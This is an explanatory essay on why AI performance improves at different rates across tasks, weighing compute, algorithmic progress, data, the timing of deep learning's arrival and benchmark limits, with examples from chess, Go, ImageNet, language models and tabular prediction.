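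Such tests show that compute helps, but the historical trend may overstate how much. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points. With that figure, compute accounts for 28 of the 37.6 points a year, or about three-quarters. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a study by Adamczewski that found hardware to be about twice as important as software in chess, which would make compute's share two-thirds. The rest would come from better software, the part that the Stockfish research described earlier tried to explain.

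Even when software accounts for less than half of the progress, it can replace a lot of hardware. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer.

### Why Go programs improved faster than chess programs

Go programs gained more than twice as many rating points a year as chess programs. The growth in compute could explain most of that difference:

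| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in compute, in powers of ten | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Elo points for each tenfold increase | 242 | 246 |
| Points a year that compute accounts for | 34 | 71 |
| Points actually gained a year | 37.6 | 84 |

Chess and Go programs gained almost the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, but compute grew about twice as fast for Go. That faster growth accounts for about 37 points, or 80%, of the 46-point difference in yearly gains. If compute for Go had grown only as fast as for chess, Go programs would have gained about 47 points a year.

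That is the best evidence that compute can explain why one task improves faster than another, but it has weaknesses. The 84 points a year is an average since the 1970s, while the compute data start in 1990. The Go ratings are converted from players' ranks and the handicaps they gave, so a Go point may not represent the same improvement as a chess point. A different conversion would change both the 84 and the 246, and the two games would no longer seem to gain equally from compute.

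Better methods also led Go developers to use more compute. In 2006, they began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. MoGo's developers adopted it and by 2008 were running their program on supercomputers. Spending on hardware peaked again when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Because a new method had made extra compute worth buying, part of the improvement that compute seems to explain came from the method.

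Go programs with similar compute also differed a lot in rating. A typical program was about 400 points from the trend line, compared with 180 for chess.

Compute also helps explain why programs beat the best players at Go about twenty years later than at chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue did in the 1990s.

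### Why the same compute can produce different gains

Chess and Go may be unusual in gaining equally from compute. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,058 deep learning papers and found much larger differences between tasks.

In theory, a system's error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. In the highly flexible networks that deep learning uses, the number of internal weights has to grow along with the number of examples, so it also quadruples. Training compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as much compute.

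To see how much compute real systems needed, Thompson and colleagues fitted this relationship for each task:

compute = constant × (1 / error)^α

In theory, α is at least 4, and the higher it is, the less a task gains from extra compute. Few papers reported how many operations their systems used, so the team usually multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time. This measure accounted for between 29% and 68% of the variation in performance on five tasks. English–German translation was an exception because its systems all used similar amounts of compute.

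| Task | α | Fall in errors with ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible in theory | 4 | 44% | 16 times |
| Question answering | 7.7 | 26% | 208 times |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | about 14 | 15% | 16,000 times |
| Object detection | about 50 | 4.5% | 10^15 times |
| Finding names in text | about 50 | 4.5% | 10^15 times |
| English–French translation | about 50 | 4.5% | 10^15 times |

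If developers increased compute equally on every task, the logarithm of the error would fall more than six times as fast for question answering as for object detection. Compute grew only twice as fast for Go as for chess. How much a task gains from extra compute could therefore matter more than how much compute it gets.

These values of α are imprecise, however. For ImageNet, Thompson and colleagues also had enough data to count the operations needed to process one picture. With that measure, α was 9 (95% interval: 7 to 13.9), and compute accounted for 43% of the variation in performance.

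Faulty benchmarks can also make α too high. Suppose a system is marked wrong on 10% of a benchmark's problems, 4% because of its own mistakes and 6% because the official answers are wrong. If more compute halves the system's own mistakes to 2%, the measured error falls only from 10% to 8%, and the estimated α is about three times the true value. A task could therefore seem to gain little from compute because its benchmark is nearly saturated.

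Even an accurate α wouldn't fully explain why some tasks improve faster, because it would show that question answering gains more from compute than translation does but not the reason for the difference.

### Dividing the credit on ImageNet

Separating the effects of compute and better methods requires systems that differ in both, and many such systems have been tested on ImageNet. When Thompson and colleagues added publication year to their ImageNet analysis as a rough measure of better methods, it accounted for another 12% of the variation. Compute remained just as important, and three years of better methods helped about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

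Erdil and Besiroglu built a fuller model from an extended version of the same data:

accuracy = σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data)

effective compute = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

Here σ is the logistic curve, and compute is measured relative to AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Each year of better methods adds 0.159 to effective compute, about as much as multiplying actual compute by 2.8. The paper's main estimate is similar, with better methods halving the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months).

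How to divide the credit depends on which change comes first. If one starts with AlexNet and adds compute before better methods, each contributes a different amount than in the opposite order. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore averaged the contributions over every possible order, a solution known as Shapley values. These are the shares for the improvement from AlexNet to four later systems:

| Later system | Better methods | More compute | More data |
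|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |

All four systems had error rates about 24 percentage points below AlexNet's. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that methods and compute were about equally important overall. But the split varied widely, and methods contributed about twice as much as compute to the first two systems' improvement.

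An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, shows the effect of methods more directly. Karpathy added modern techniques to a neural network from 1989 without using more compute or data, and its error rate fell by more than half.

Estimates of how quickly methods improve also depend on the chosen level of performance. Early systems can reach an easy target with a modest increase in compute, so later methods appear to contribute little. The same systems might need an enormous increase to reach a hard target, in which case later methods appear to account for nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu found that this choice could change one estimate for ImageNet by about a factor of ten. One task could therefore show faster progress in methods than another only because its target was harder.

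Outside deep learning, experimenters have separated the effects of hardware and methods by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite one such experiment, in which the difference in progress between two kinds of optimisation problem came entirely from methods. Newer hardware made programs about 20 times faster on both, but better methods made them about 9 times faster at linear programming and about 50 times faster at a version in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

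Developers working on any task can use faster chips, but a better method may help with only one task. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite a survey of algorithms by Sherry and Thompson, which found little or no improvement in methods for about half of the problems studied. Methods for many of the others improved at least as fast as computer hardware. Cheaper hardware can explain why many tasks improved together, but the differences between them must come from other factors, such as methods, spending or how much each task gains from compute.

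### Methods that work better at scale

Dividing the credit between compute and better methods is even harder if a method's value depends on how much compute its users have. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied this in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate had suggested that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years and could account for less than a tenfold reduction.

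Most of the missing gain seems to appear only with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations together contributed 2.6. Multiplied, these come to roughly 3,400.

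This is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only about 29 million weights. They also warn that the result is sensitive to how fast the LSTM improves with scale. But the experiments show directly that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, at least over the range tested.

An invented example shows what this does to the division of credit. Suppose a new design is worth an 8-fold increase in compute to developers with small budgets and an 80-fold increase to those with 100 times as much compute. Developers who move from the old design and a small budget to the new design and a large budget gain the equivalent of an 8,000-fold increase:

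| Order of the changes | Gain from compute | Gain from the new design | Compute's share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 100-fold | 80-fold | 51% |
| New design first | 1,000-fold | 8-fold | 77% |

Both calculations are correct. The average is 64%, but that number depends on a convention for splitting a gain that needed both changes.

The same effect could widen the differences between tasks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for training runs of 10^16 operations, which are tiny by current standards, a decade of better methods was equivalent to only a 20-fold increase in compute. For runs at the scale of 2023, it was equivalent to an increase of thousands of times. If researchers on a neglected task can afford only small training runs, they may gain much less from the same published methods than researchers on a well-funded task.

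The problem is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure progress in their methods every few months, and argues that scale has little effect on the results over intervals that short. Histories of AI tasks usually cover much longer periods, during which compute grew by many powers of ten.

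Better methods also include better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using combinations of designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han caution against concluding that designs mattered less, because many innovations made it possible to train larger models. Large models may also gain less from carefully filtered data.

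Compute seems to explain more of the performance of models near the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models to their training compute, release period and developer. Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Compute explained only 32% of the variation across all the models, since some developers used it far more efficiently than others. For the best models, they estimated its contribution at 80–90%.

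The higher figure depends on their estimate that the compute behind the best models grew about 5,000-fold in roughly two years. Each tenfold increase adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so this growth adds 2.9. Better methods shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which adds 0.7, so compute contributed about four-fifths of the combined gain. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that compute for notable models in general grew 4.1-fold a year, or 17-fold in two years. That growth would add only 1.0, reducing compute's share to a little under three-fifths, much closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's even split on ImageNet.

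Mertens and colleagues also found that improvements in shared methods were worth an 11-fold increase in compute on difficult competition mathematics, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro's general questions. A model's training compute is the same whichever test it takes, so growth in compute can't explain this difference. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

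### The acceleration of 2026

Recent data from OpenAI show a sudden change in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The usual measure is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". At each position in a text, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of these values, so a lower loss means better predictions.

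Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the techniques developers use only harness the intelligence that comes from this training. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the three models gave the correct next piece of code an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

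In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 7.1 times as fast afterwards, by 0.156 a year.

Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. In these laws, the loss has a part that no model can remove and a part that shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the removable part is 0.50 and each tenfold increase cuts it by a fifth. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.10, the second by 0.08 and the third by 0.064. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

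The loss could fall seven times as fast on the same curve only if the logarithm of compute, adjusted for better methods, grew at least seven times as fast. If this adjusted compute had been doubling every year, it would have to grow more than a hundredfold a year. OpenAI may have found much better methods, used much more compute, or done both. The published chart plots loss against time, so it can't show which. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

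OpenAI may also have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its new models could have combined two years of ordinary research with the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

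If this explanation is right, 0.022 a year is an unusually low starting point. Over the whole period since late 2022, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. Even that would be faster than a simple scaling law predicts from steady growth in compute. But the delayed gains would be little help in predicting how quickly the loss will fall once OpenAI has caught up.

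The measurements may exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Some older models also split text differently, which can change the loss even if their predictions are equally good. The test set contains only OpenAI's code, so a larger share of code in the training data could lower the loss without improving predictions of other kinds of text as much.

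Pretraining loss also doesn't capture much of what developers now use compute for. Kaplan (2026) published a similar record for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but noted that loss doesn't include the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as coding and solving science problems. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

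Models like o3 also use more compute when they answer, because they reason at length first. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The chess and Go studies count the compute that programs use while playing, but the ImageNet and language-model studies count only training compute. If one task gains more than another from long reasoning, studies that count only training compute will attribute the difference to methods, even when much of it comes from extra compute.

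## Does it matter when deep learning first worked on a task?

Computer chips became faster and cheaper for everyone at about the same time, but deep learning overtook older methods on different tasks in different years. If AI improves fastest at a task just after that happens, it could be improving at very different rates on two tasks today only because deep learning overtook older methods earlier on one of them.

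Suppose that on any task, deep learning halves the errors in each of the first three years and cuts them by 10% a year after that. It starts to work on task L in 2012 and on task M in 2018. In 2019, errors fall by half on task M and by only 10% on task L, although progress on both tasks follows the same path.

This example combines a weaker claim, that the onset year determines when rapid progress begins, with a stronger one, that it also determines how fast a task improves afterwards. If the stronger claim is true, the curves for different tasks should look alike once we line them up by years since onset. The weaker claim could be true even if each task then improved at its own speed.

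### When deep learning overtook older methods

| Task | Onset | Result that marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011 | Microsoft researchers cut the share of wrong words in recorded phone calls from 23.6% to 16.1% |
| Image classification | 2012 | AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% on ImageNet, against 26.2% for the runner-up |
| Translation | 2016 | Google's neural system made about 60% fewer errors than its predecessor, according to human raters |
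| Language understanding | 2018 | BERT raised the record on GLUE, a collection of reading tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5 |
| Protein structure | 2018 | DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 59 out of 100 on the hardest proteins, against about 40 for the best system two years earlier |
| Chess | 2017–2020 | AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020 |
| Weather forecasting | 2022 | DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures |
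| Prediction from tables | by 2026 | Neural networks passed tree-based methods on TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets |

Some of these dates are debatable. AlphaZero needed specialised chips, so its win didn't mean neural networks were better on an ordinary computer. Another neural program, Leela, won a season of the main computer chess championship in 2019, but according to the Stockfish 11 announcement, Stockfish won the title back that October, still without a neural network.

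The date for language is a bigger problem, because neural networks had already taken over many language tests by 2018, and the systems that BERT beat were mostly neural networks too. On one test, in which a program picks the sentence that answers a question, neural networks first appeared in 2014 and did no better than the existing trend. By the usual definition, then, onset came several years before the acceleration. The acceleration in 2018 came from a particular kind of deep learning, in which a large transformer first learns from unlabelled text.

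A task's onset year also depends on how good the older methods were. Weather forecasters had been improving their physics simulations for half a century, so a neural network had to be very accurate to beat them. Neural networks had much weaker methods to beat on ImageNet.

### Lining up tasks by years since onset

Scores on three of the tasks can be roughly compared. In the table, the protein error is 100 minus the score. The ImageNet errors are from the winning contest entries, so the 2015 error is lower than the 4.5% given earlier for a single network.

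| | Phone calls | ImageNet | Hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with older methods | 23.6% | 26.2% | about 60 |
| Error at onset | 16.1% (2011) | 15.3% (2012) | 41 (2018) |
| Later error | 6.3% (2016) | 3.6% (2015) | 13 (2020) |
| Factor by which errors fell at onset | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Yearly factor after onset | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Time for errors to halve after onset | 3.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |

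The jumps in performance when deep learning first worked were similar, but errors then took about three times as long to halve on phone calls as on proteins. This is evidence against the stronger claim.

Each benchmark's ceiling could explain some of the difference. Suppose 5% of the words in the phone calls are so unclear that no listener could reliably get them right. The avoidable error then fell from 11.1% to 1.3%, or by a factor of 1.5 a year, close to the 1.6 on ImageNet. But ImageNet has bad labels, and correcting for those would raise its rate too. With three tasks and uncertain ceilings, we can't tell whether there is a common curve.

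Even the similar jumps are weaker evidence than they look, because people remember these results for being large. The size of a jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses AlexNet's error rate without extra training images, 16.4%. It estimates that this result equaled three years of earlier progress when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. The contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, so the earlier rate of progress is uncertain.

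### Stockfish before and after its neural network

The chess program Stockfish offers a better test, because its developers have measured its strength for years both before and after it adopted a neural network. Stockfish looks many moves ahead and assigns a value to each position it reaches. Until 2020, it calculated that value from chess concepts that experts had written into the code, such as king safety. The new method uses a small neural network trained on evaluations of millions of positions. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of the calculation.

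Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests from August 2020. The neural network version was 93 Elo points stronger than the old one in 60,000 games on a single processor thread, and 89 points stronger in 40,000 games on eight threads. At the 99 points per doubling of computer speed that Erdil and colleagues used, a 93-point gain is equivalent to using a computer about 1.9 times as fast.

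The developers' announcements show how fast the program improved before and after:

| Versions | Period | Elo points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | May 2014 – January 2016 | 110 | 69 |
| 8 to 11 | November 2016 – January 2020 | 150 | 47 |
| 11 to 12 (network added) | January – September 2020 | about 130 | – |
| 12 to 13 | September 2020 – February 2021 | at least 35 | about 76 |
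| 14 to 18 | July 2021 – January 2026 | up to 178 | 39 |

Most of these gains appear on the Stockfish blog or in the announcements of Stockfish 13, Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18. The 130-point figure for version 12 comes from Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

The network brought a jump and perhaps a few months of faster gains, but no lasting acceleration. Since 2021 Stockfish has improved a little more slowly than in the years before the network. An average that includes the jump hides this. The Stockfish 14 announcement puts the gain since version 7 at about 80 points a year, but without the 130 points from version 12 it would be about 50.

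Elo ratings may understate the recent gains. Strong programs draw more of their games, so a better program has fewer chances to win.

Deep learning could also have helped a lot despite the steady pace if the old method was about to stop improving. When the developers removed the hand-written evaluation from the program in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to project documentation quoted in a forum post called *SF wiki exploration*. The gap had grown by nearly 160 points in three years, more than the announced gains of versions 13, 15 and 16 combined. Most of the improvement after 2020 therefore seems to have depended on the network. However, the developers had little reason to keep refining the old evaluation once they had a better one, so this doesn't show how much it could have improved.

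### Why some tasks came first

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by Bernard Koch and David Peterson, traces the rise of deep learning to a change in how the US government funded AI research. By the mid-1980s, funders had lost patience with projects that made big promises but had few measured results. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the defence research agency DARPA, proposed a speech recognition contest. Researchers would test their programs on recordings they had never seen, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods.

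The two entries in the first contest, in 1987, were a Carnegie Mellon University system that followed rules written by experts and a statistical model from the company BBN that learned from recordings. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN won narrowly, then won clearly the next year against a larger field. Similar contests spread to translation, text search and computer vision, and gave researchers a way to settle arguments about methods that decades of debate had left open.

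This helped neural networks because a contest rewards accuracy alone, so a method could win even if nobody could explain why it worked. But neural networks needed a lot of labelled data and fast hardware. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips, made for video games, could greatly speed up training. ImageNet then supplied 1.3 million labelled pictures, which the project could afford only by paying online workers very little to label them. According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million internal weights where LeNet had about 10,000. Other kinds of machine learning couldn't make nearly as much use of the new chips and datasets.

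Their account fits the order of the first few tasks. Speech recognition had contests from 1987 and large collections of transcribed recordings, and image classification had ImageNet. Labels were expensive for most language tasks, and the large gains there came after researchers learned to train networks on unlabelled text.

Protein structure prediction fits less well. Researchers had held a shared contest every two years since 1994 and had a public archive of known structures, yet deep learning took the lead only in 2018. This suggests that data and a benchmark weren't enough, though they may have been necessary.

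Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts even more weight on infrastructure. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy (2022) writes that the 1989 researchers would have recognised AlexNet's design and training method at once, so most of the credit should go to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and image search possible. He describes the work of AlexNet's creators as the "final assembly", and can't think of any single thing anyone could have done to bring AlexNet forward by ten years.

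AI researchers partly share this view. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been if each of five inputs, taken separately, had been halved. Respondents thought halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But the differences between the five inputs were fairly small, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some may have misunderstood the question.

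Karpathy's own experiment, described earlier, is evidence against this, since better ideas alone more than halved the 1989 network's errors. But researchers may have needed fast computers to discover those ideas, because they had to try so many others that failed.

Infrastructure better explains why deep learning took off in the 2010s than why it worked on some tasks before others. Anyone could buy the same graphics chips in 2012, but the onset years in the table above span more than a decade.

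### Tasks where older methods held out

Chess and draughts show that AI can improve quickly at a task without deep learning. Draughts programs had passed the best human players by the mid-1990s. In chess, the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list had 1,631 points in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and 3,586 in November 2024 (Adrien, 2024). That is an average gain of 49 points a year over four decades, mostly without deep learning.

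Chess also had a jump as large as AlexNet's without deep learning. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found very regular progress on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018, except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of earlier gains. A new version of the program Rybka took the lead that year, just as the association began using faster computers. Both seem to have contributed to the jump.

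Tables are the opposite case, because deep learning still did worse than other methods on them after it had transformed other fields. Many practical predictions start from a table, such as a bank's list of past loans with a column showing who repaid. For years the best methods were ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of simple questions (is the income above $40,000?), and an ensemble combines hundreds of such trees. This works well on tables that mix numbers with categories and have missing entries. Researchers designed neural networks for tables, but trees still did better in comparisons published in 2022 and 2023.

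One reason was that every table has its own columns. A network trained on a million photographs can use what it learned about edges and textures on the next photograph, but training on a table of loans helps little with a table of blood tests. Researchers had to train a new network from scratch for each table, often with only a few thousand rows.

Researchers got around this by training networks on artificial tables. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) creates a set of variables that influence one another at random, generates a table from them, hides some of the answers and trains the network to fill them in. After training on enough of these tables, the network can read the rows with known answers in a real table and predict the missing answers in a single pass, with no further training.

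The method has worked. TabArena, the usual benchmark, includes standard tree-based methods such as XGBoost and random forests, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). Kong and colleagues ranked 67 methods and settings on it, giving a random forest with default settings 1,000 Elo points:

| Method | Type | Sorting into categories | Predicting numbers |
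|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Neural network, single pass | 1,769 | 2,055 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | Mixture of many models | 1,670 | 1,851 |
| TabPFN-3 | Neural network, single pass | 1,642 | 1,867 |
| RealMLP | Neural network trained on each table | 1,437 | 1,623 |
| Random forest, default settings | Trees | 1,000 | 1,000 |

RealMLP came twelfth in both rankings, and no standalone tree ensemble finished above it. Judging by its rating, TabFM would beat the best standalone tree ensemble in at least 87% of comparisons on sorting tasks. AutoGluon can include trees in its mixture, but it also includes an earlier single-pass neural network. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that an enhanced version of that network beat AutoGluon while taking less than a tenth of the time.

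TabFM's lead is reliable but small. Its average error was only about 5% lower than AutoGluon's at sorting rows into categories and 2% lower at predicting numbers, whereas AlexNet's error on ImageNet was 42% lower than the runner-up's. TabArena also covers only tables in which the rows to predict resemble the rows with known answers. A bank whose customers change from year to year has a harder prediction problem. TabFM trained on tables of at most 16,384 rows and 100 columns, so tree-based models may still be the better choice for a company with millions of rows.

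### Methods borrowed from other tasks

Deep learning often first worked on a task when someone brought in a method from another task. The best example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017. Its layers used a kind of shortcut connection that other researchers had devised for image classification two years earlier. BERT applied the transformer to language understanding in 2018. By the end of 2020, researchers had used it to classify photographs as well as the best convolutional networks did, and the second version of AlphaFold had adapted the transformer's central mechanism, attention, to proteins. Kong and colleagues now use attention on the rows and columns of tables, and mark positions with a method that also came from language models.

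Stockfish borrowed its network design from shogi, and its recent versions learned from positions evaluated by Leela, a program that follows the approach DeepMind developed for Go. The Stockfish team now trains networks on more than 100 billion of these evaluations.

Tasks on which deep learning first worked later have an advantage, because their researchers can borrow methods that others have spent years improving. This may be why errors halved faster on proteins after 2018 than on phone calls after 2011. But DeepMind also put a large team on proteins, and three tasks are too few to show a trend. If the advantage is real, the speed of progress depends on the calendar year as well as on how long ago deep learning first worked on the task, so we shouldn't expect tasks that started at different dates to follow the same curve.

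### Is the onset year a cause or a result?

One objection is that the onset year explains nothing by itself. It is the year when neural networks became the best method for a task, so saying that progress took off because of onset is nearly circular. If research attention, data and compute determined the onset year, they are the real explanation.

The objection is largely right about data and compute. AlexNet needed ImageNet and graphics chips, and both came first. Similarly, neural networks began to win on tabular data only after researchers had found an unlimited supply of training data.

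Most of the research attention, by contrast, came after deep learning first worked on image classification. Few people expected AlexNet's success, and neural networks were out of fashion at the time. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012, and they performed far better than the rest. A year later, almost all entries used it. Koch and Peterson estimate that papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013 while work on other methods stayed level.

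Bao and Li traced the same shift in 22,651 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2022, and in 5,163 papers from a third conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013. The conferences increasingly favoured deep learning over older statistical methods. Scientists who had been successful before 2013 adapted more slowly, and their work lost influence.

Chess and tabular data also show that attention to a task doesn't ensure that deep learning will work on it early. Volunteers had tested changes to Stockfish for seven years before the network was brought over from shogi, a game with far fewer programmers working on it. Researchers had spent years on neural networks for tabular data without outperforming tree-based models.

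But the effect of deep learning's onset is hard to separate from that of research intensity after 2012, because researchers rushed into the field. ImageNet errors fell quickly between 2012 and 2015, when the new method still had many easy improvements left and thousands of people began to look for them. Stockfish offers a comparison, because its developers were already organised and testing heavily before they added a neural network. The network brought a jump in playing strength but no lasting increase in the rate of improvement, which suggests that some of the sustained acceleration on ImageNet came from the extra people and computers.

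When deep learning first worked on a task also matters less once a single model handles many tasks. BERT improved results on many language tasks within weeks of its release, so they all have nearly the same starting date. If AI then improved at those tasks at different speeds, the starting date can't explain the difference.

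## Why do tasks still improve at different speeds when one model does them all?

A new general-purpose model can be far better than its predecessor at one task and hardly better at another. These are scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for two of the company's models:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar puzzle games | 7.8% | 99.9% | 9.4 |
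| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.2 |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical questions | 60.5% | 63.4% | 0.1 |
| Internal Design Tasks | Design | 47.4% | 50.0% | 0.1 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |
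| LifeSciBench | Life science | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.02 |

Some of this unevenness comes from the benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on DeepSWE, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra, but only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another software benchmark, where Astra scores 57.9%. DeepSWE may therefore be too close to its ceiling to show much progress. OpenAI also changed two settings when it ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which may have raised its score. But these problems are unlikely to account for all of the unevenness.

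Training compute and the onset of deep learning are the same for every task that one model attempts, so neither can explain the remaining differences in speed by itself. Some tasks may gain more from the same increase in compute, as question answering did compared with translation in the 2010s. The training data may have included more relevant material for some tasks than for others, or the company may have trained the model specifically for some of them. Tasks also differ in verifiability, which is how easily and reliably someone can check an attempt.

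### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the broadest comparison of how fast AI improves in different domains. It uses nine existing benchmarks that have public scores for many AI systems and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. METR estimated time horizons much as it had for software, but adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

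| Domain | Benchmarks or data | Best 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, Mock AIME, MATH, GPQA | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

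Models were far worse at using websites and desktop programs than at software and mathematics, but they weren't improving more slowly. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take 21 to 27 months at one doubling every four months, so models were about two years behind at using websites and desktop programs.

Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused much of the lag. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found that more than three-quarters involved them. A model can plan a task perfectly and still fail because it misses a button. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it. The weakness has since shrunk. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and GPT-6 Astra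 92.7%, according to OpenAI.

Driving is the only domain in the comparison that clearly improved more slowly. Its horizon doubled every 20 months, growing 1.5-fold a year, while the horizon on Mock AIME, a mathematics contest, doubled every three months, growing 16-fold a year. But the driving figures are for Tesla's software, a separate system with its own training data and computers, so its slow progress is not evidence about why one model improves unevenly. METR also relied on unusual data, the average distance Teslas drove before the driver had to take over, taken from a website that collects owners' reports. It noted that Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead.

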